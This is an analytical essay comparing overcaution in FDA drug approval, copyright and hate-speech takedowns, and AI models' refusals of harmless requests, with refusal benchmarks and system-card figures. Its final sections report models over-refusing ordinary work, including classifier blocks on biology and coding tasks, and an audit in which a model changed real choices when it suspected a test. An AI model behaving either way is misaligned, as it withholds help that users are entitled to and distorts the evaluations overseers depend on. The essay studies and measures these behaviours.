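The finding of leniency depends mostly on the size of the trial. If a prostate cancer trial had only the conventional 1,345 patients in each group, the same formula would approve about 4% of ineffective drugs, which is looser than the current standard. For common, milder diseases, the analysis supports larger trials with a stricter approval threshold, which would stop more bad drugs and also miss fewer good ones.

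The formula can also be used in reverse to find how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify current practice. For the conventional trial in the table, R is about one third, so the FDA in effect treats a wrongful approval as three times as bad as a wrongful rejection, whatever the disease.

Several of the assumptions favor new drugs. The calculation counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm from a wrongful rejection, although a drug with the modest effect assumed in the trials would remove only part of that burden. It also assumes that every drug has the same side effects. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a drug has even odds of working. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working, the best tolerance for false approvals would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the argument for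 varying the cutoff with the severity of the disease doesn't depend on them.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Officials might be too cautious even if nobody blamed them, because many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. Psychologists call this omission bias when it leads people to accept the greater harm. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), most people would vaccinate their own child only if the vaccine's risk was well below 9 in 10,000. These reluctant people accepted a risk of about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some accepted none, even though refusing the vaccine would leave the child facing a risk of 10 in 10,000 from the flu.

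In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron found that the reluctance shrank sharply when they said the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. It grew when they said the danger fell on a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group.

Some evidence suggests that these answers predict behavior. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed magazine subscribers and found that mothers who showed the bias were more resistant to whooping cough vaccination. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed the bias were less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

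Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that the bias mattered much. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate, and clear majorities said yes when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. They argued that the earlier method of asking for a maximum acceptable risk had made people look more opposed to vaccines than they were. People's choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, and for some that was the disease. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women to imagine a sick child. The women rated the symptoms as equally severe, and remembered them equally well, whether a vaccine or a disease had caused them. The study tested perception and recall, so the cause of the symptoms might still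 affect people's choices.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which suggests that people show more of the bias when judging a decision than when making one. A regulator with no omission bias would still have reason to be cautious if voters and legislators had it.

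Political scientists have also studied this incentive. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to claim credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about their ten most important recent decisions. On average, the managers said that in about a quarter of these decisions they had protected themselves by passing over the best option for the organization. Managers may underreport such behavior, and neither work concerns drug reviewers in particular.

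### The case for caution

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains why the FDA guards its reputation, tracing much of the agency's authority to the trust that doctors, companies and politicians place in its judgment. Doctors prescribe drugs they have never used partly because the FDA has checked them. If a disastrous approval damaged that trust, patients might refuse good drugs as well as bad ones, so officials who protect the agency's reputation may also be protecting patients. If so, the harm from a false approval is greater than the 0.07 in Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation, which counts only harm to the people who take the drug.

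A wrongful approval can also be harder to reverse than a delay. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023. When the FDA rejects a drug, the company can usually reapply with more data.

Some drugs that moved quickly through review have seriously harmed patients. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. This case doesn't show that speed was the cause, since slower reviews have also let dangerous drugs through. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for a general pattern and found that drugs approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times.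 The FDA disputed their data.

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, such as longer survival, for only 43% of them, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. If half of all candidate drugs work, only about 22% of approved drugs would be ineffective even under the very lenient cutoff for pancreatic cancer. That figure isn't strictly comparable to the 57% of uses without a confirmed benefit, because an unproven drug may still work, but the gap makes it hard to argue that the FDA is too strict with cancer drugs in general.

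The FDA is also not always stricter than its counterparts abroad. According to *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, 33% of the 814 rare-disease approvals that the FDA granted from 2011 to 2023 had no matching authorization in Europe. Companies may have decided that some of those drugs weren't worth selling there, so the figure doesn't cleanly show which regulator was more cautious.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

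Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, tried to make the agency faster. His main program gave vouchers to drugs that served national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing, and aimed to cut their review from 10 to 12 months to one or two. Applications still had to meet the same legal standards. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss.

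Critics suspected that companies that met the president's demands on prices were getting favorable treatment. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the one- to two-month timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Blum and Rubin (2026) complained more broadly about politics at the agency in *Political interference threatens drug safety standards*.

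Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the program, though the health department says the pilot is continuing. The fast reviews did save time, but it's too early to know whether they missed any dangers, because rare side effects can take years to appear. The FDA also chose which drugs to speed up and gave them extra staff attention, so the results don't show what would happen if it reviewed every drug this way.

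The agency had also begun publishing the letters that explain why it won't approve a drug. This let outsiders examine its rejections and could have made wrongful ones easier to find. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seems to have stopped too. In July the FDA's Kyle Diamantas retreated from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

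The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, comes closer to Montazerhodjat and Lo's proposal. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft's first approach is to calibrate trials to the rate of false approvals. That approach would change how companies analyze evidence without making the tolerance for error depend on the disease. In October the FDA (2026) announced a new framework for rare diseases, but it is too recent to have results.

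Slow reviews may result from understaffing rather than caution. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after the mass departures of 2025. The agency also lacks a permanent leader, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on December 1 that some analysts expect this to last for the rest of the president's term.

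### Caution under a clear rule

The 2.5% cutoff is a very clear rule. Other parts of the FDA's job are vaguer, especially judging whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so vagueness may explain some of the agency's caution. But it can't explain why the same cutoff applies to pancreatic cancer and diabetes. Fear of blame is a plausible explanation. An official who follows the customary cutoff can point to it if an approval proves mistaken, whereas one who accepted a 28% risk of false approval would have to defend that choice personally. If fear of blame is the reason, the clear rule protects cautious officials, and making it clearer would not save the patients who are waiting.

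Drug approval separates two conditions that occur together in the Texas and Arkansas hospitals, where doctors faced both an unclear exception and lopsided penalties. Lopsided penalties alone can cause overcaution, and the remedy is then to weigh wrongful caution too, for example by publishing rejections or estimating the lives lost to delay. A developer that penalized harmful answers but never counted needless refusals could likewise end up with an overcautious model, even if its policy were clear.

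## Over-removal by online platforms and liability for wrongful takedowns

A website that receives a complaint about a video faces a choice much like an FDA reviewer's. Keeping an unlawful video can be expensive, while removing a lawful one usually costs the site nothing. Congress wrote this imbalance into American copyright law, whereas the imbalance in drug approval comes from which mistakes the public notices.

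### How notice and takedown works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields hosts from damages for their users' copyright infringements if they follow a procedure known as notice and takedown. Section 512 of the copyright statute, reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, has four main steps:

1. The copyright owner or an agent sends the host a notice identifying the work and the material to remove. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and swears under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner.
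2. The host removes the material "expeditiously" and promptly tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, which must include a name and address, consent to be sued in federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the user believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender has sued the user by then.

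The user swears to a belief about whether the material is lawful, but the sender swears only that they have authority to complain.

Hosts never have to comply with takedown notices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, and an owner who sues a host for ignoring one still has to prove infringement. But damages can reach $150,000 per work. If a host thinks it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that much over a home video, keeping the video has an expected cost of $15, which is probably more than the video will ever earn. A host that removes the video in good faith is not liable to anyone, even if the video turns out to be lawful. It can lose this protection by ignoring a valid counter-notice, but many hosts state in their terms of service that they need not restore anything.

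The vague part of the law is fair use, which permits some unauthorized copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Courts decide it by weighing four factors, and a host can seldom predict the result. Under the takedown procedure, the host doesn't need to, because a host that removes everything on request is safe however a court would have ruled.

### Test notices

In 2003, Oxford researchers tested whether hosts check complaints. They put a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, on one British and one American website and posed as complainants. They were shocked at how easily providers take down lawful material, according to EDRi's *Study* (2004), a report from a network of digital rights groups. The American procedure offered some protection, because completing the complaint there would have meant lying under penalty of perjury.

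The Dutch group Bits of Freedom repeated the test in 2004 by complaining to ten internet providers about an 1871 text by Multatuli, who died in 1887. EDRi reported in *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text* (2004) that seven removed it without looking at the page or checking who was complaining. European law required hosts to act immediately once they knew of apparently illegal content. Nas (2004) asked in *The Multatuli Project* whether this left hosts any time to hear from the customer first.

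In a test in India, six of seven companies over-complied with deliberately flawed takedown notices. *Intermediary Liability in India* attributes this to the uncertain criteria in the country's rules for hosts. But the companies also risked liability if they refused, so the test can't establish how much of their caution came from the uncertainty. In Shreya Singhal v. Union of India (2015), India's Supreme Court reduced that risk without clarifying the criteria. It held that only a court order or government notification, not a private complaint, gives a host the knowledge that can make it liable. According to asialaw, the court recognized that letting private complaints create liability would encourage indiscriminate takedowns.

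For the British, American and Dutch tests, the researchers chose material that clearly did not infringe copyright. But all these tests together covered only 19 hosts, and they do not measure how many real complaints are false.

### An audit of real notices

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a sample from an archive of 108 million removal requests sent over six months in 2013. They and a team of law students checked 1,826 requests by hand.

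Of the takedown requests, 4.2% targeted the wrong material. One complaint about songs by Usher pointed to the film *The House of Usher*, and another about the television series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*. A larger share, 28.4%, raised questions about their validity. The most common problem, found in 15.4% of requests, was that they didn't meet the statute's requirements, usually because the sender hadn't properly identified the work or the material. Another 7.3% involved a possible fair use.

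A questionable request may still be justified. More than two thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing or file-search sites, where even a badly written complaint may concern a film that was in fact pirated. Other choices in the study probably made the figure too low. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the material, often because it was already gone, so they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

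Almost all the requests (99.8%) concerned Google's web search. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that news reports had applied the result to all takedowns. The objection is fair, and Urban and colleagues had warned against this themselves. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, 70.2% raised serious questions, but one person had sent more than half of them. Without that sender, the figure was 36.8%.

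The audit measured requests, not removals, but Google reported granting about 97.5% of requests overall. If that rate applied to the web search sample, at least 25.9% of its requests were both questionable and granted, even if every refused request was questionable. The people affected couldn't use the counter-notice procedure, because it doesn't cover search engines.

Urban and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders. Most hosts said they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything they were asked to. One host with a careful review process described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Some hosts with loyal users and few notices pushed back, partly because users who felt badly treated might leave. That risk discouraged wrongful removal, much as penalizing unhelpfulness in training discourages needless refusal by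 a model.

Counter-notices did little to correct mistakes. Only one host or rights holder received more than a handful a year. One rights holder had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices and received seven counter-notices in two years, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew the rights holder would never sue them there. An ordinary user has to give the accuser a home address and risk a lawsuit from, say, a film studio, so the procedure seems to attract people who are hard to sue more than people whose material was lawful. It is also too slow for some disputes. When YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign commercials in October 2008, a wait of ten business days would have used up much of the time left before the election.

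### Comments deleted under hate speech laws

Fines for leaving up illegal speech could encourage the same caution. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) allowed large fines against social networks that systematically failed to remove such speech. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments on 60 large media and political pages in Germany, France and Sweden. Software checked the pages every eight to ten minutes for two weeks in each country in the summer of 2023. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared.

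Legal experts then judged a random sample of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in Germany and France, and every deleted comment in Sweden (813 on Facebook and 811 on YouTube). The last column of the table combines their judgments with the deletion rates.

| Pages | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
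| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that fear of fines may explain why nearly all the deleted German comments were lawful. The YouTube figures are consistent with this, but the Facebook figures are not, because German pages lost about half as many lawful comments per thousand as French pages, which the German law didn't cover. The study of German Facebook pages before and after the law also found only a slight rise in deletions. A high share of lawful comments among those deleted can simply mean that few people posted anything illegal.

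The comments classed as lawful include insults, gibberish and spam, and spam made up 29.5% of the deletions on the Swedish Facebook pages. The experts applied criminal law to short comments without being able to investigate the writer's intent, and when a comment was a reply, they couldn't see what it was replying to. Nobody could tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment.

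A platform that deletes a lawful comment may be applying its own rules correctly. The European Commission says 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. Deleting a lawful insult under a rule against insults is like a language model refusing a request under a policy the user dislikes. The study also can't establish its suggestion that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal, because nobody reviewed the comments that stayed up.

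### Suing over a false notice

The US copyright statute contains some counter-liability, meaning legal liability for unwarranted caution or for wrongly demanding it. Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages, including legal fees, that result when a host relies on the claim and removes the material. The same applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice. The host pays nothing for removing the material, so section 512(f) can reduce over-removal only by discouraging false notices and gives hosts no reason to examine the notices they receive.

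Successful claims are rare. In 2004 a federal court found that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had used copyright notices to suppress embarrassing internal emails, and the company paid $125,000 to settle. In 2015 another court awarded about $25,000, mostly legal fees, to a student journalist and the company behind WordPress.com in a case where the defendant never appeared.

The leading case began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music had YouTube remove it. Lenz got it restored with a counter-notice and then sued. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp*, decided in 2015 and amended in 2016, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice. But the court required only an honest belief that the use was unauthorized, not a reasonable one. Davis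 Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its Dancing Baby Fair Use Decision* (2016) pointed out that the court also left open how careful the review must be. When the court amended its opinion, it dropped a statement that failing to consider fair use raises an issue for trial, according to WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016).

This subjective test favors senders who don't look closely. Someone who studies a video may realize that it is a fair use and then can't honestly complain about it, but someone who only glances at it still can. Eric Goldman's blog post *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case* explains that deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge, but Lenz was unable to use that theory. When software sends thousands of notices, perhaps no one held any belief about a particular video.

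The subjective test protects careless accusers much as New York Times v. Sullivan protects careless newspapers. The argument for that protection is weaker here, because the accuser is asking a host to remove someone else's speech. But an objective test would also have a chilling effect. A photographer without a lawyer might ignore real infringement rather than risk paying damages if a judge disagreed about fair use.

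The other weakness is that senders owe only proven losses, and removing a home video rarely causes any. The court let Lenz seek nominal damages for harm that Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs' *Finding IP Value* describes as unquantifiable, and the parties settled in 2018, 11 years after the notice. Urban and colleagues' sample implies about 4.5 million plainly mistargeted requests in six months. Ten awards of $100,000 each would have cost senders an average of 22 cents per mistargeted request, which is too little to pay for a person to look at each one.

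There is no sign that section 512(f) has improved the notices. An earlier audit of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005 found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31% of them, close to the 28.4% in the 2013 sample. The two samples differed too much in senders and coding to prove that nothing changed, and both predate the Lenz ruling.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires a platform that removes content to explain the removal to the user and hear an appeal. If the user is dissatisfied with the outcome, an independent dispute body can review the case. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal material, and stop processing complaints from people who frequently file plainly unfounded ones. Refusing their complaints penalizes false accusers without requiring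 anyone to sue or prove a loss.

In February 2026 the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed, or about 50 million. This rate can't be applied to all removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. It also combines online shops with platforms that host speech. According to figures on Kieran Maynard's blog, *DSA appeals*, the retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions and YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to correct them.

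MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body in Dublin, had overturned more than three quarters of the platform decisions it reviewed through August 2025. That figure includes cases the center decided for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the disputed post. The center's rulings aren't binding, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, lists platforms' participation and information sharing among the dispute system's main constraints.

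The dispute bodies also hear complaints about posts that platforms wrongly left up. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026 and found both wrongful removals and wrongful failures to remove, according to Courthouse News. For victims, the main problem is often that a platform won't act. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a test in which platforms removed only 57% of the illegal content that the organization HateAid reported, even after it had used every available remedy.

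The 50 million reversals are real corrections, and far more than American counter-notices seem to achieve, but they don't show that platforms now remove lawful material less often. A platform could keep removing too much and restore only what users contest, in which case lawful material would stay down whenever the user gave up. Measuring a change would require the same reviewers to judge random samples of removals from before and after the law took effect, and neither the Commission's figures nor the dispute bodies' come from such a comparison.

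### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The act protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. Unlike the copyright statute, it has no counter-notice process and no penalty for false requests.

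These incentives strongly favor removal, by the same arithmetic used earlier for punishing speech. Suppose that wrongly removing an image costs a platform $50 in lost business and goodwill. If enforcers penalized every violation, the platform would minimize its costs by removing any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. If they penalized only one violation in a hundred, the threshold would still be below 10%. It is too early to say how many lawful images platforms have removed as a result.

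The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform duties. When enforcement began, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the act gives people, especially children, recourse against exploitation and extortion (FTC, 2026). Copyright law had left a gap, because a person in an intimate photo can't send a copyright notice unless they own the copyright, which usually belongs to whoever took the picture. Speed also matters more here than in most copyright disputes. Others can copy an image within hours, and no later ruling can make them forget it, while the person who posted a lawful image can usually wait a few days to get it back.

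This is a good argument for removing images quickly, and even for accepting a fair number of mistakes. But it isn't a reason to deny users the right to contest the removal of a lawful photo. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and let them appeal while the image stayed down.

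## How often models refuse harmless requests

A language model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Anyone can measure it by sending the model many harmless requests and reading the answers, whereas outsiders rarely see what a platform has removed. Two testers can get very different rates from the same model because each has to decide which requests are harmless and which answers count as refusals.

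### Judging the requests and the answers

Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest questions themselves, in ten types such as figurative language and historical events, and classed each answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Justin Cui and coauthors gave up some of that care for scale when they built OR-Bench in 2024. According to TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026), an essay from an AI research group, OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, including a harder subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic requests to catch models that answer anything. Software generated the requests and other software checked that they were harmless. Cui and coauthors acknowledge that some ambiguous or even toxic requests may have passed this check, and if a model rightly refuses one, the test counts that as a mistake.

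Neither test is based on the developer's own policy. A developer can write one that is, but it then also decides which refusals count as errors.

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the answer for phrases like "I'm sorry", but this misses answers that politely change the subject. Alexandra Souly and coauthors found a related flaw in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful: simple checks counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no refusal language, even if the answer was useless. On a test of harmless requests, the same checks would count a useless answer as help. Many testers now use another language model to judge the answers, but such judges can misclassify ambiguous cases or score models related to them too highly.

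Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, scored the answers by hand, but the partial refusals are still hard to interpret. The category includes answers that refuse and then help anyway, answers that misunderstand the question, and answers in which the model correctly says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number. Half of the partial refusals by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, were responses to questions about the private details of fictional characters.

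Sometimes the best response is a clarifying question or a partial answer. If someone asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, a model might reasonably ask why, or give safety information without a precise lethal dose. TAIRC proposes that testers decide in advance which response each request calls for, including a clarifying question, a limited answer or a referral to a human, and then score how much useful help the model gave. This would make testing slower and more open to dispute. But if testers can only record answers and refusals, they have to count a clarifying question as one or the other, and they will misjudge models that have learned to give partial help.

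RefusalBench, which Aashiq Muhamed and coauthors presented in 2026, measures a different kind of refusal, using finer categories. It gives models questions with flawed source documents and scores whether they notice the flaw and identify its type. Accuracy fell below 50% when there were several documents, and the models were sometimes overconfident and sometimes overcautious. Declining because the evidence is bad is a separate skill from declining because the answer is dangerous, so a single refusal rate that combines the two is hard to interpret.

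### What a correlation between models can show

The best-known result from OR-Bench is that, across 25 models, those that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. TAIRC gives the rank correlation as 0.878, where 1 would mean the models ranked in exactly the same order for both kinds of refusal.

This correlation is good evidence that a high refusal rate on toxic requests gave buyers little information about a model's judgment, since a model could achieve it by refusing more of everything. It doesn't show that making a model safer has to make it less helpful. A correlation across models can't show how changing one model's training would affect it, and a new model could improve on both measures at once. The 25 models also came from only eight families, and models from one company share methods and data, so they amount to fewer than 25 independent cases. A rank correlation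 also doesn't show how many more harmless requests a model refuses for each additional harmful one. And if some of the "harmless" requests were in fact toxic, both lists partly measured refusal of toxic requests.

Experiments that change a single model are more informative. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses against jailbreaks on a small version of Meta's Llama 3. One defense cut the success rate of attacks to 5.46%, but the defended model then refused 75.96% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test. Cui and coauthors likewise found that adding safety instructions made models refuse more toxic and more harmless requests, by amounts that varied from model to model. These results show a trade-off for particular methods applied to particular models. Zhang and colleagues'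 own method balanced the two better than the defenses they compared it with, which suggests that some of the extra refusals came from crude methods.

### Single questions and conversations

Yuan and colleagues extended XSTest to 12 types of question, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe ones. They added translation requests, role-play, moral dilemmas and strong emotion, such as wanting to "burn every memory" of someone. Their four models differed widely on the safe questions:

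| Model | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 23.4% | 4.0% |

(The text of the paper puts Qwen2-VL's overall rate at 57.2%, but its table shows that this is the rate for role-play alone.)

All four models defined sarin gas when asked. Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, refused 40% of questions like how to "strangle" a tangle of Christmas lights, and 48% of those about historical events. It also refused a larger share of unsafe questions than the other three, about 91%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1. Four models add little to the evidence for the OR-Bench correlation, but they fit the same pattern.

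Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an ethics debate or a player in a magical world, each followed by 20 prompts that are safe in that setting but often not outside it. The models did much worse on these prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with more than 60% of them on average, and Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

The test's design doesn't support the conclusion that models become overcautious in long conversations. The model received the scenario's description only on the first turn, and after that it received only the newest prompt and up to four of its own previous answers. By the twentieth turn, it would have had to infer from those answers that it was still in a game, whereas an ordinary chatbot can usually look back at the start of a conversation. Some of the refusals may have been sensible given the text the model had. The prompts were also riskier than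 the single questions when read without their scenario. The test does show that these models often failed to use a harmless setting they had to infer, which could matter for software that trims old messages to save money.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

The models in those studies are now old, and newer figures come from system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) compared several models on the same requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless requests touched on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic counted a refusal when a model declined to engage. It tested each model both without standing instructions and with those used on claude.ai.

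| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | The same, with instructions | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | The same, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On the website, even Sonnet 5 refused only about one harmless request in 65, and Fable 5.1 refused about one in 300. The OR-Bench pattern is also absent, since the rank correlation with instructions between caution on harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones is zero. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but Fable 5.1 had the fewest needless refusals and handled harmful requests as well as any other model.

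The website's instructions made all four models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they cut unsafe answers to harmful requests by about 4.9 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.34 points. If one sensitive request in a hundred is harmful, then among 10,000 such requests the instructions would prevent about five unsafe answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. They would be worth having if an unsafe answer did at least seven times as much harm as a needless refusal. That seems likely for the worst requests, but it is less clear for the answers that Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged most often. Many of those answers discouraged drug use but described how to inject more safely.

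Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because Anthropic revises the test between releases. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model's older card, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. All three models took the same test, so the newest was somewhat more prone to over-refusal than the other two. The September table used a later version of the test, so we can't tell from it whether Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.5.

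Low rates on this test are also weaker evidence against the legal analogy than they seem, because Anthropic describes the harmless requests as clearly benign and tests ambiguous ones separately. Like the XSTest questions, these requests can detect a model that reacts to frightening words, but not one that is overcautious only where the policy is unclear.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hasn't said which way the behavior changed. The audit was separate from the refusal test, so the figure doesn't directly apply to it. But harmless requests written to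 sound alarming are fairly easy to recognize, and a model that recognized them as a test might answer more readily than it would for a customer.

### Filters for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic ran the September test without the separate filters around its most capable models. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has classifiers that detect dangerous biology and cybersecurity content. Anthropic gives vetted users access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. It kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

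When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters usually passed the requests they flagged to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 had reported "very low rates of over-refusal", which was accurate for the model itself, but a biologist using the product with its filters would have met far more refusals than that suggests.

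The filters also interrupted ordinary programming. Terminal-Bench tests how well a model completes jobs by typing commands into a computer. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card, reports that on 20.9% of its trials, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Whether this counts as a refusal depends on the tester. Vals AI published one set of scores that accepted Opus 4.8's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The user does get an answer, often a good one, and on most coding tests Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity filters lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

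In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company rewrote the document that tells the classifier what to block and what to allow, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples based on that document and checked that the classifier still caught dangerous research. Most of the requests blocked at launch were evidently ones that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later.

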